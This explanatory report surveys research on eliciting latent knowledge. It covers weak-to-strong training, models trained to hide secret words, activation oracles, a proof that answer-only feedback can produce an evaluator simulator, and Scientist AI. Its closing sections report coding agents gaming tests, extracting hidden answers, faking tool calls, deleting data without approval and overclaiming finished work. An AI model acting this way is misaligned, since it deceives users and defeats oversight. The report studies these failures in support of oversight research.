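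They scored the results by the share of the gap recovered, as Mallen and colleagues did. Suppose the small model gets 60% right, while the large model gets 75% right when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones. The large model has then recovered half the gap. If it had imitated its supervisor, the small model, perfectly, it would have recovered none, so this design directly measures how far a model departs from simulating its supervisor.

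On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, models could recover over 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost nothing when the supervisors were very small. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, models usually recovered about 10%. The labels treated as correct in that task are human judgments, so a model that recovered the whole gap would be an excellent human simulator.

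Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped less, or did some harm, when the two models were closer in size.

The large models still copied many errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a model that is always right agrees with it 70% of the time, so any agreement above 70% has to come from shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, without the confidence term, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the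 language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but identifying that moment would have required the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, likewise warns against training the strong model for too long and finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective.

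The larger the model, the less it copied its supervisor's errors, even though larger models have more capacity to learn them. This may be because learning how a much smaller model goes wrong does little to help a language model predict human text, whereas learning how people go wrong helps a lot. The result may therefore not carry over to the vault, where the observer is human. Burns and colleagues raise this problem and connect it with the human simulator.

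The researchers therefore tried an extreme case in which imitation took no skill. They added text to each question that gave the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?"

| Share of the gap recovered | Ordinary questions | Supervisor's answer in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the supervisor's labels | About 20% | 0.2% |
| With the confidence term added | About 80% | 4.6% |

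The 4.6% has a margin of error of almost 11 points either way, so it's hard to distinguish from zero. Of the experiments here, this one is the most relevant to the vault. The large model kept its abilities, but once the supervisor's answer was easy to find, training taught the model to repeat it. A predictor wouldn't have the viewer's opinion written into its input, but if it already contains a good model of people, working out that opinion could be almost as easy as reading it.

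Errors that the large model couldn't predict did much less damage. In a smaller experiment, the researchers flipped labels at random, and the model trained on them became substantially more accurate than the labels. When they gave the supervisor a subset of the large model's own features, the large model could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them. This supports the earlier point that one systematic mistake in a set of labels matters more than a random one.

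More hopefully, Burns and colleagues also found that training a large model on the flawed labels made the truth easier to find inside it. A probe trained on correct labels could read the right answer from the model's activations 78% of the time after this training, compared with 72% before it. A model fully trained on correct labels reached 82%. The probe was noticeably more accurate than the model's own answers, but someone still has to supply its correct labels.

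The vault's designers hoped to avoid flawed labels by training on easy cases. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as models with no such training, or slightly worse. This suggests that training on easy cases may not help with hard ones, but the evidence is not very direct, since chess tests whether a model can find the best move rather than whether it reports what it has found.

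The language models had probably read many similar questions with people's answers before the experiment, which would have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. To check this, Burns and colleagues used image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older network with an accuracy of 56.6%. A probe trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same model with correct labels, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and 74.9%. A model's ability to outperform its supervisor therefore doesn't depend entirely on having seen human answers.

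### Models that deny what they know

In the work described so far, models gave wrong answers because of their context or labels. In 2025, researchers began training models to use a particular fact while denying knowing it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduces a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it, as in the party game Taboo. Its training examples were hints that left out the word and replies that rejected wrong guesses, but the model learned to reject correct guesses as well.

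In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used the same game and added two other kinds of secret. One model follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but won't reveal it. Another gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that it has any information about the user's gender. The researchers checked that each model used its secret. For example, the advice-giving model chose answers that suited the user's gender much more often than the original model did.

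A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using various extraction methods. In all three settings, the most effective methods involved writing the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish the sentence, which requires no access to its internals. Methods that read the activations also helped consistently, but less. One of these, the logit lens, lists the words the model would be most likely to produce next if its computation stopped at a middle layer.

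The success of such a simple trick suggests that the training had tied the denial to the model's usual way of starting a reply. If the owner started a human simulator's reply with "The truth about the diamond is:", the simulator would still complete the sentence with what a viewer would believe, because it isn't suppressing a different answer.

The researchers chose all the secrets themselves, so they knew the correct answers. But in some settings, a plausible guess could do well. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that someone can sometimes work out the Taboo word from the hints, and a random guess about gender is right half the time. Training on such a narrow subject could also have left unusual traces in the activations, making the methods that read them look better than they are. To guard against this, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models on ten times as much unrelated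 conversation as secret material.

### Asking one model about another's activations

Activation oracles are closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In one example, an oracle given activations from a model trained to play Taboo identifies the aim of the game and the secret word, "tree". Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles could work in quite different settings, and that more varied training consistently improved their performance.

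According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines a question-and-answer set called LatentQA with classification tasks and a prediction task. In the prediction task, the oracle receives the activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words before or after it. The text provides the right answers, so no one has to label the data. But the text is an observation, like the footage in the vault, so this task rewards the oracle for recovering an observation.

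*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a problem called text inversion, which makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle can use the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text, answer from that text alone, and score as well as an oracle that reads what the model has worked out. The human simulator uses the footage in almost exactly this way.

Taboo partly guards against text inversion, because the secret word never appears in the text. But an oracle could reconstruct hints about leaves and branches and guess "tree" from them. A stricter test would train two copies of a model on different secret words and run the same neutral text through both. An oracle that relied on the text would give the same answer for both copies.

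The paper proposes several changes, including better training conversations and the use of activations from more layers and positions. According to the paper, the largest improvements will probably come from a better prediction task that needs no human labels. For the vault, such a task would have to reward answers that go beyond what any sensor recorded, and it's hard to see where those answers would come from.

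*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model as the reporter, instead of a separate decoder, so that the reporter can use the model's internal state directly. Some earlier studies support this idea, finding that models explain their own computations better than other models do. But access to the internal state was never the main difficulty in the vault, since the human simulator has it too. A second persona could also readily use the model's knowledge of people, and the availability of that knowledge was Christiano's original reason for thinking that imitating an observer might be simpler to learn. If people can check the persona's training reports only against what they can see, those reports won't rule out imitation.

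### Every experiment had an answer key

Mallen and colleagues didn't use questions that defeat human experts, because nobody would have had the correct answers needed to measure progress. They relied instead on sandwiching, in which a method may use only labels from people who know less than the model, and better-informed people then score the results. The measurement-tampering datasets work similarly, since their makers knew the truth but withheld it from the methods.

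*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires the correct answer, so an owner who doesn't know whether the diamond is there can't use it. The method finds internal features that respond more strongly to the correct answer than to wrong ones, and keeps those that make the model more likely to give the correct answer. It then adds these features to the model's activations and counts the resulting answer as elicited knowledge. The same steps would work for a wrong answer, by selecting features that make the model more likely to give that answer. The paper's averages are also unreliable. It reports 84.7% for its method and 78.5% for CCS, but the six results in its table average 83.4% and 74.0%.

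Sandwiching does test a method without giving it the answer, which the owner wouldn't have either. But the owner may face facts that nobody could explain to them within the budget, and these experiments include none. People understand and write about sums, secret words and the tone of film reviews. A reporter that always gave the answer a well-informed person would believe could therefore do very well in these experiments and still miss tampering that no human understands.

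Like the measurement-tampering datasets, the experiments also leave out the planner, so nothing was searching for cases that would fool the probe. Burns and colleagues list the effect of this kind of pressure among the open questions. Researchers could study it using statements they know to be true or false, which they can't do for facts that nobody understands. They could let a search choose the statements a probe rates most likely to be true, and count how many are false.

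## A 2026 proof that judging answers alone cannot guarantee honesty

Experimenters can score a method only on questions that somebody can answer, but a proof can also cover questions that nobody can. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) turns ARC's informal argument about the two reporters into theorems. Its main result is that training may produce an AI that tells its evaluator what the evaluator already believes, even if the evaluator never made a mistake during training. The proof assumes that training could just as well produce any AI that earns the highest possible reward, so the result's importance depends largely on whether real training works this way.

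### The vault as a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable. Decisions are an agent's choices, and utilities measure how well things went (here, the training reward). Everything else is a chance variable. Arrows into a chance variable or a utility show what it depends on, while arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it decides.

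Here is the vault as a diagram of this kind, for the single question "Is the diamond there?"

| Variable | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Chance | Nothing |
| Y: whether the diamond is there | Chance | The plan |
| The camera's picture | Chance | The plan and the diamond |
| D: the AI's answer | Decision | The plan and the picture |
| E: the evaluator's judgement | Chance | The picture |
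| U: the reward | Utility | The answer and the judgement |

The reward is 1 if the AI's answer matches the evaluator's judgement and 0 otherwise. The diamond doesn't directly affect the reward, because the evaluator can see it only through the camera.

The diagram also has no arrow from the plan to the judgement. A real owner could read the list of actions but couldn't follow it, so the diagram simplifies by treating the owner as if they hadn't seen it. The preprint's basic reward formula assumes the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic, so the diagram has to show an evaluator's ignorance as a missing arrow.

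A variable is observable for a decision if an arrow runs from it into that decision, and latent otherwise. The diamond is latent for both the AI and the evaluator, but the AI can guess better because it also sees the plan. A latent variable can become observable if a new instrument adds an arrow to the diagram. For example, astronomers had predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846.

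The designers can train the AI in only some of the circumstances it will meet. In the diagram, a change of circumstances replaces the probabilities of one or more variables, as when replays go from rare to common. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that supplies a policy, or way of answering, for every such change. They call an agent robustly capable if its policy for each change earns the highest possible expected reward. In their example, an AI reports the weather from a station's measurements, and the wind gauge jams at zero. If the reward depends on the real wind, a robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

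### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is what the AI considers most likely. If o stands for everything the AI observes and P_AI for the probabilities in its own model of the world, then:

honest answer = the value y with the highest P_AI(Y = y | o)

A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes the linesman took a bribe. The first referee lacked information, and the second had a bad model of the world. In the vault, the honest answer under plan B is "no", which is false in the 2% of runs where the diamond is still there.

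By Theorem 4.1, honesty and truthfulness coincide if the AI has enough information and a good enough model. Let P* be the true probabilities, and suppose the AI's observations o always determine the true value y* of Y, so that P*(Y = y* | o) = 1. Then the AI's best guess is always y* above some level of capability.

The proof measures capability by regret, the expected reward an agent gives up compared with the best policy. It builds on an earlier theorem by two of the authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Roughly, an agent can't do well under every change of circumstances unless its model of the world is nearly right. In almost all environments of a certain kind, if the agent's regret stays below δ, the probabilities in its model are off by at most a constant times δ. If that constant is 20 and δ is 0.01, the error is at most 0.2. The AI then gives the true value a probability of at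 least 0.8, which makes it the best guess because any probability above one half would.

For such an AI, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. The AI doesn't even need to be that well informed. If someone could always reward it for true answers, its best policy would be to give its best guess, which is honest by definition.

Two of the theorem's conditions fit the vault badly. The first is that what the AI sees completely settles the answer, but nothing it sees under plan B completely settles whether the diamond is there. The second is that the AI's answer doesn't influence anything else the reward depends on. This holds while the reporter answers questions about recorded cases, but can fail once the planner uses the answers to choose plans.

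### An evaluator who errs during training

Suppose the training set has 1,000 cases. In 900 of them the camera works, and the evaluator is right every time. In the other 100, the evaluator sees a replay of an old recording and always says "yes", although the diamond is gone in 98 of them. The AI can tell from the plan when the video is a replay, so it can also predict that the evaluator will say "yes".

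Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some observations o in training:

most likely value of E given o ≠ most likely value of Y given o

By Theorem 5.1, if this happens, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Since the reward is for matching E, the best policy is to answer with the most likely value of E. But an agent that earns the full reward under every change of circumstances must also have a nearly correct model of the world, so it considers a different value of Y most likely. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a more general name for ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator needn't be human. In the example, an honest AI answers "no" to all the replays and earns 900 points, while the evaluation simulator earns 1,000.

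The definition compares the most likely values, so an evaluator can be wrong fairly often without making a learnable mistake. Suppose the replays fool the evaluator 40% of the time, and nothing the AI sees distinguishes those cases from the rest. Answering "no" then matches the evaluator in 60 replays out of 100 and answering "yes" in 40, so the honest answer still scores higher. If the replays fooled the evaluator 60% of the time, the simulator would score higher.

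The theorem covers only agents that earn the highest possible reward, and real training usually stops short of that, so the result is less serious for real systems than the word "every" suggests. The honest AI in the example earns 90% of the maximum. But more training brings a model closer to the maximum, and an agent at the maximum has learned every learnable error. This fits the weak-to-strong experiments, where large models often picked up more of their supervisors' errors as training went on.

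### An evaluator who errs only afterwards

Now suppose the designers remove the replays. The evaluator is right about all 900 remaining cases, so the honest AI and the simulator earn the same reward.

| | Points with 100 replays in training | Points with no replays in training | Answer to plan B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 900 | No |
| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 900 | Yes |

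Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the most likely values of E and Y agree everywhere in S, the set of circumstances available for training, but differ somewhere outside it. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S may then produce the evaluation simulator.

The proof compares two reward functions. The first gives 1 for the answer most likely to be true, and the second gives 1 for matching the evaluator. Within S, the same policies maximize both. An agent that robustly matches the evaluator therefore gets full reward in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. Given plan B, that agent answers "yes".

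In a similar example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI trained on an engineer's correct labels for computer code may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say.

Economists know some ways to get honest answers by rewarding them. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. But the auction takes the bidders' wishes as given, and the auctioneer has to hand over the object. In ELK, training has to shape what the AI aims at, and the AI has to stay honest later, when honest answers bring no reward.

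### How much the theorem proves

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce the simulator. It gives no probability, and it would still hold if 999 out of 1,000 training runs produced an honest AI.

The proof also depends heavily on what "indifferent" means. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this definition, because a strategy that might produce any agent with full reward might produce the simulator, which is one of those agents.

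The preprint's abstract omits this condition. It says that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, which is stronger than what the theorem establishes. Gradient descent reaches some solutions more easily than others, a tendency called inductive bias. This bias could favour the honest AI every time, even if the feedback concerned only the AI's answers, though a developer would still need good reason to believe it did. ARC tried to create such a bias with its penalties on complexity and computation time, and the theorem doesn't count against those attempts.

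The theorem also doesn't cover feedback that depends on the AI's internal state. In the preprint, an agent is only a rule for answering, so two networks that give the same answers always earn the same reward. A designer who could read a network's belief about the diamond could reward one and not the other. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work. But the designer would have to know that they were reading the belief about the diamond and not the evaluator's opinion, and they couldn't learn this from the labels for the 900 easy cases.

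The preprint assumes that the AI and the developers share the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch. This assumption favors the developers in Theorem 5.2. If they can't be certain of honesty when the AI has a variable that means exactly "the diamond is there", they are no better off when it has none. But the assumption is a limitation of Theorem 4.1, because it isn't clear what an honest answer would be about something the AI has no variable for.

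A critic could say that all this only restates underdetermination, the familiar fact that a finite set of examples never determines the answers to new cases. The same is true of every image classifier, and many of them work well.

That is a fair criticism of Theorem 5.2. Its proof uses a lemma that applies to any two goals that agree in training, and does not show that the simulator is more likely than an agent that is honest except on Tuesdays. The reason to worry about the simulator in particular is still the informal argument that imitating a person may be simpler than translating. Theorem 5.1 is harder to dismiss, because there the labels favour the wrong answer.

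The preprint also states its conditions exactly, so anyone who claims their training method guarantees honesty now has to explain which condition the method does not meet.

Evidence on how today's models behave is limited. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then tests how well a single stated probability predicts its other outputs. For the best models, that probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance, so the beliefs they state mostly fit the rest of their behaviour. But a simulator that answers every question as a viewer would could also pass this test, because the inferred belief comes from its outputs too.

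### Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. They argue that an AI trained to imitate people can pick up human goals and deceit, and that an AI trained to maximise reward may deceive people to get more of it. An AI that only estimates probabilities would have no goal that a false answer could serve.

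Scientist AI would combine a world model, which proposes theories of what caused the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to work out the probability of an answer. If someone wrote "the diamond is safe", the system would treat that as proof only that someone wrote it. Whether the diamond is safe would be a latent variable, one of several possible causes of the sentence, including the writer's intentions. An owner could then ask about the diamond itself rather than about what people say.

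Bengio and colleagues also want a training objective with only one optimal solution, so that more computation brings the system closer to the correct probabilities. They expect theories with a hidden agenda to do badly, because the agenda makes a theory longer and longer theories start with a lower probability. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered.

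A formal version appeared a year later in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It requires every training record to be marked either as a fact, such as a direct measurement, or as a claim somebody made. If a record contains a claim, the system must consider the truth of that claim as a possible explanation. The objective J must be zero for the correct probabilities given the data and above zero for any others. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both this paper and the impossibility preprint.

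The impossibility result, Theorem 5.2, doesn't require the AI to have goals in any deep sense, so a pure predictor trained to match an evaluator's judgements would have the same problem. But Scientist AI isn't supposed to learn from such judgements. If its objective really had a single optimum and training reached it, training wouldn't favour the honest predictor and the simulator equally. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Scientist AI as its designers describe it.

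Whether anyone can build it is much less clear. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting the records but gives no algorithm. No real predictor will reach the optimum, and those that fall equally far short of it may include simulators.

The data must also give the system's variable "the diamond is there" the right meaning. The variable could instead come to mean "well-informed people would conclude that the diamond is there". Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would have to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and claims from many different sources, and that a single fact usually explains all of these more briefly. This argument works well against crude mistakes. For example, if an audit found an empty pedestal while the camera showed a diamond, "a viewer would believe the diamond is there" can't be the right reading.

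It works less well against a reading that also accounts for the audit. The preference for short theories could even favor the wrong reading. With the sizes Christiano made up in 2021, pointing to people's beliefs takes 9,000 fewer bits than translating, and by the 2025 paper's arithmetic, even ten bits matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues treat the dominance of factual explanations as an assumption that needs testing. One test they suggest is to ask the system whether a claim is true and whether people make that claim, then compare the answers. They say their design doesn't fully resolve ELK, partly because the system may hold beliefs it can't put into words.

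They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution. The guarantee is that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss and C is a limit on how much training can increase that share. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors, all underestimating the danger.

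A human simulator makes coordinated errors without planning any harm, because one simple rule leads it to underestimate the danger whenever a viewer would. The number of separate answers that must be wrong is therefore a poor guide to how rare such a predictor is.

### Training under better and worse evaluators

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), each training prompt describes the real evaluator. When the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. The paper reports two small experiments.

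In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from political texts, each written from one of four perspectives: strongly or moderately progressive, and strongly or moderately conservative. The prompt named the perspective. Afterwards, the researchers gave the model a new label, "unbiased", and asked it for 1,350 pairs of texts, with each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides. An AI grader judged 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels.

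Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0% with the same "unbiased" instruction. Training on the biased texts therefore lowered the unlabelled model's score by about 32 points, and the labels prevented 15 points of that drop. The grader was also closely related to the model that wrote the training texts, so the paper treats the result only as an indication of direction. A bigger limitation for the vault is that "unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative labels, so the model had to find a midpoint. The vault's owner needs a model to go beyond the best evaluator in training.

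The second experiment comes closer to that. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer, which was wrong about half the time, and had to say whether it was correct. A label described how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale that corresponds to a number s in this reward table:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
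| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. After training, the researchers used the label s = 0, which represents an evaluator who gives no credit for agreeing with a wrong answer.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
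| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column seems to be a share of all cases, because it and the accuracy add up to nearly 100%. If so, the original model accepted almost every wrong answer. The averages for the correct labels combine six training runs in which the model learned to follow the labels with three in which it kept agreeing with the user.

The unlabelled model shows what can happen when training doesn't favour either answer. When the user is wrong, saying "incorrect" always earns 1, and saying "correct" earns s, which averages 1. A model that can't see s therefore expects the same reward either way. After training, this model accepted wrong answers about as often as before. This is only one small case, but it fits the idea that when expected rewards are equal, other influences, such as where training starts, determine the outcome.

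With correct labels, there was no tie, because the honest answer earned more whenever s was below 1, as it was in about half the training examples. So the model had already been trained with evaluators who rewarded honesty, and only had to keep answering honestly for stricter ones. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at s = 0.25, outside the training range. They could do this because they knew the sums, but the vault's owner has no equivalent test for tampering that nobody can detect.

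The method assumes that the model will believe the description of an ideal evaluator. The model could instead use the labels only to identify which real evaluator it is dealing with, and treat an impossible evaluator as the most similar one it has seen. The paper acknowledges this objection. It suggests that a model would probably believe the label at least to some extent, because believing labels helped in training, but says this is uncertain and deserves more attention. It also argues that people can describe the flaws in their feedback more easily than they can give flawless feedback.

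That seems plausible for flaws people know about, like a weakness for flattery. The simulated evaluator in the arithmetic experiment had only that flaw. The reward always depended on whether the user's sum was correct, so the evaluator was never fooled, however suggestible it was. An owner watching a convincing recording has a different flaw, and can't describe a trick they haven't noticed.

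## Overseeing AI agents through tests, logs and their own reports

An AI that guards a diamond with plans no human can follow is still hypothetical, but people already judge the work of AI coding agents mostly by its observable results. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands until it reports that a task is finished. This can take hundreds of steps, and few people read them all. Most check whether the tests pass, read the agent's closing report, and perhaps look at the log of commands.

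Suppose someone asks an agent to fix the discount calculation in an online shop, with 20 sample orders as tests. The agent can repair the calculation. It can also add code that recognises the 20 orders and returns the expected totals, so that the tests pass and customers still pay the wrong price. The parts of the vault match this example fairly well:

| In the vault | With a coding agent |
|---|---|
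| The diamond | Software that works |
| The camera's picture | Passing tests |
| The locks and traps | Edits to files and commands |
| Replaying an old recording | Returning the expected totals for the 20 test orders |
| A planner that scores plans on the picture | Training that rewards passing tests |
| The reporter | The agent's closing report |

The comparison is weakest for the reporter. ARC's reporter is trained separately and only to answer questions, so it has no work of its own to misdescribe. A coding agent both does the work and reports on it, and training often gives a single reward for both. The agent can therefore earn more reward by making unfinished work look finished in its report.

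### Three scores for the same model

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and had to decide what a passing result showed. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often passed by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

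| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

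METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models. It also found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup, though it notes that prompts and task instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review was for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

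### Reports that go beyond the work

Agents can also mislead people in their written reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of Sol. The model changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although OpenAI says it knew this was false. When someone challenged it, it found that the script had simply assigned the known answer to the result.

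OpenAI also saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. It says that such behaviour remained rare in absolute terms, and that overclaiming is usually among the less severe kinds of misbehaviour it detects. OpenAI also gave Sol the beginnings of past conversations to continue and compared the results with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in the company's internal coding work, Sol more often took serious actions that a user would object to, such as deleting data without approval.

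Smaller errors in reports are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents. It counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. Some of these claims may have been true, because the definition includes unsupported claims.

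In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfinished. In another, the agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. Nobody had tampered with the tests or the health check in either case, and their results were accurate, but they didn't establish what the agent had claimed.

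Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would admit to leaving work undone. They asked 12 models to review collections of files and used the logs to check which files each agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs.

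| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That it had read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| That the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users knew it still had to be finished. These rates don't apply to agents' work in general, because the researchers designed demanding reviews after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

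A long task may also involve several agents reporting to one another. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic, another AI company, admitting that its Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The user may then receive a false claim from an agent that had no part in the work.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the overclaiming, which correspond closely to the two cases in the impossibility proof. Graders in training may sometimes have rewarded convincing reports of work that the agent hadn't done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming it. The experiment doesn't show which is right, but some evidence supports the first. OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.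 It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues still found the later GPT-5.6 models misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

The errors also tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer can trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success.

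Agents can misreport their work without tampering with the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, confirmed 13 overclaims. A search for tampering across 504 steps found no case where an agent had marked a test to be skipped, and none where its version of the project passed while the original tests failed. In the 288 steps with readable commands, the agent always ran the tests before its final message. These results are reassuring about crude tampering, but the search would miss the discount code that recognises the sample orders, because that code passes the original tests too.

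### What a person can still check

Most of these failures are much easier to deal with than the ones in the vault, because a person with enough time can find out what happened. They can try placing a twenty-first order in the shop, or check which version of the service is running. When users challenged a false claim in the sessions Yang and colleagues studied, resolving the problem typically took three user messages and under six minutes of the agent's time, though some cases took far longer.

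Much of the checking can also be automated. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, to compare each claim in a report with the log of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them.

These scores measure agreement with people who read the same logs, and logs can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. For today's agents, the obvious remedy is to have separate software write the log where the agent can't change it. This is worth doing but, like the second camera, it doesn't guarantee that the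 record is true.

An agent may also report something false because it doesn't know any better, which isn't the failure that ARC described. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent told a user that its change would create the missing tables in a database. The tables were still missing, and after the user complained, the agent discovered that its code discarded every command that was supposed to create them. There is no evidence in this account that the agent had known this earlier. If it hadn't, there was no latent knowledge to elicit, and the remedy was to test the code.

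At other times the agent lies. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define lying as generating statements the model believes to be false. The unverified equation fits this definition if OpenAI is right about what Sol knew. Of the remedies Wang and colleagues tested, prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception worked best.

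Unlike a lying agent, a human simulator doesn't need a motive to hide anything. It would answer as a viewer would, even if the prompt asked for honesty. Success in making lying agents honest is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on a simulator. Agents that overclaim also don't show that training has produced simulators.

### Rewarding a separate confession

If one reward for the whole performance encourages agents to hide their failures, designers can reward the report separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to write a confession. It lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A judge model scores the confession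 only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task and then admits it can earn both rewards.

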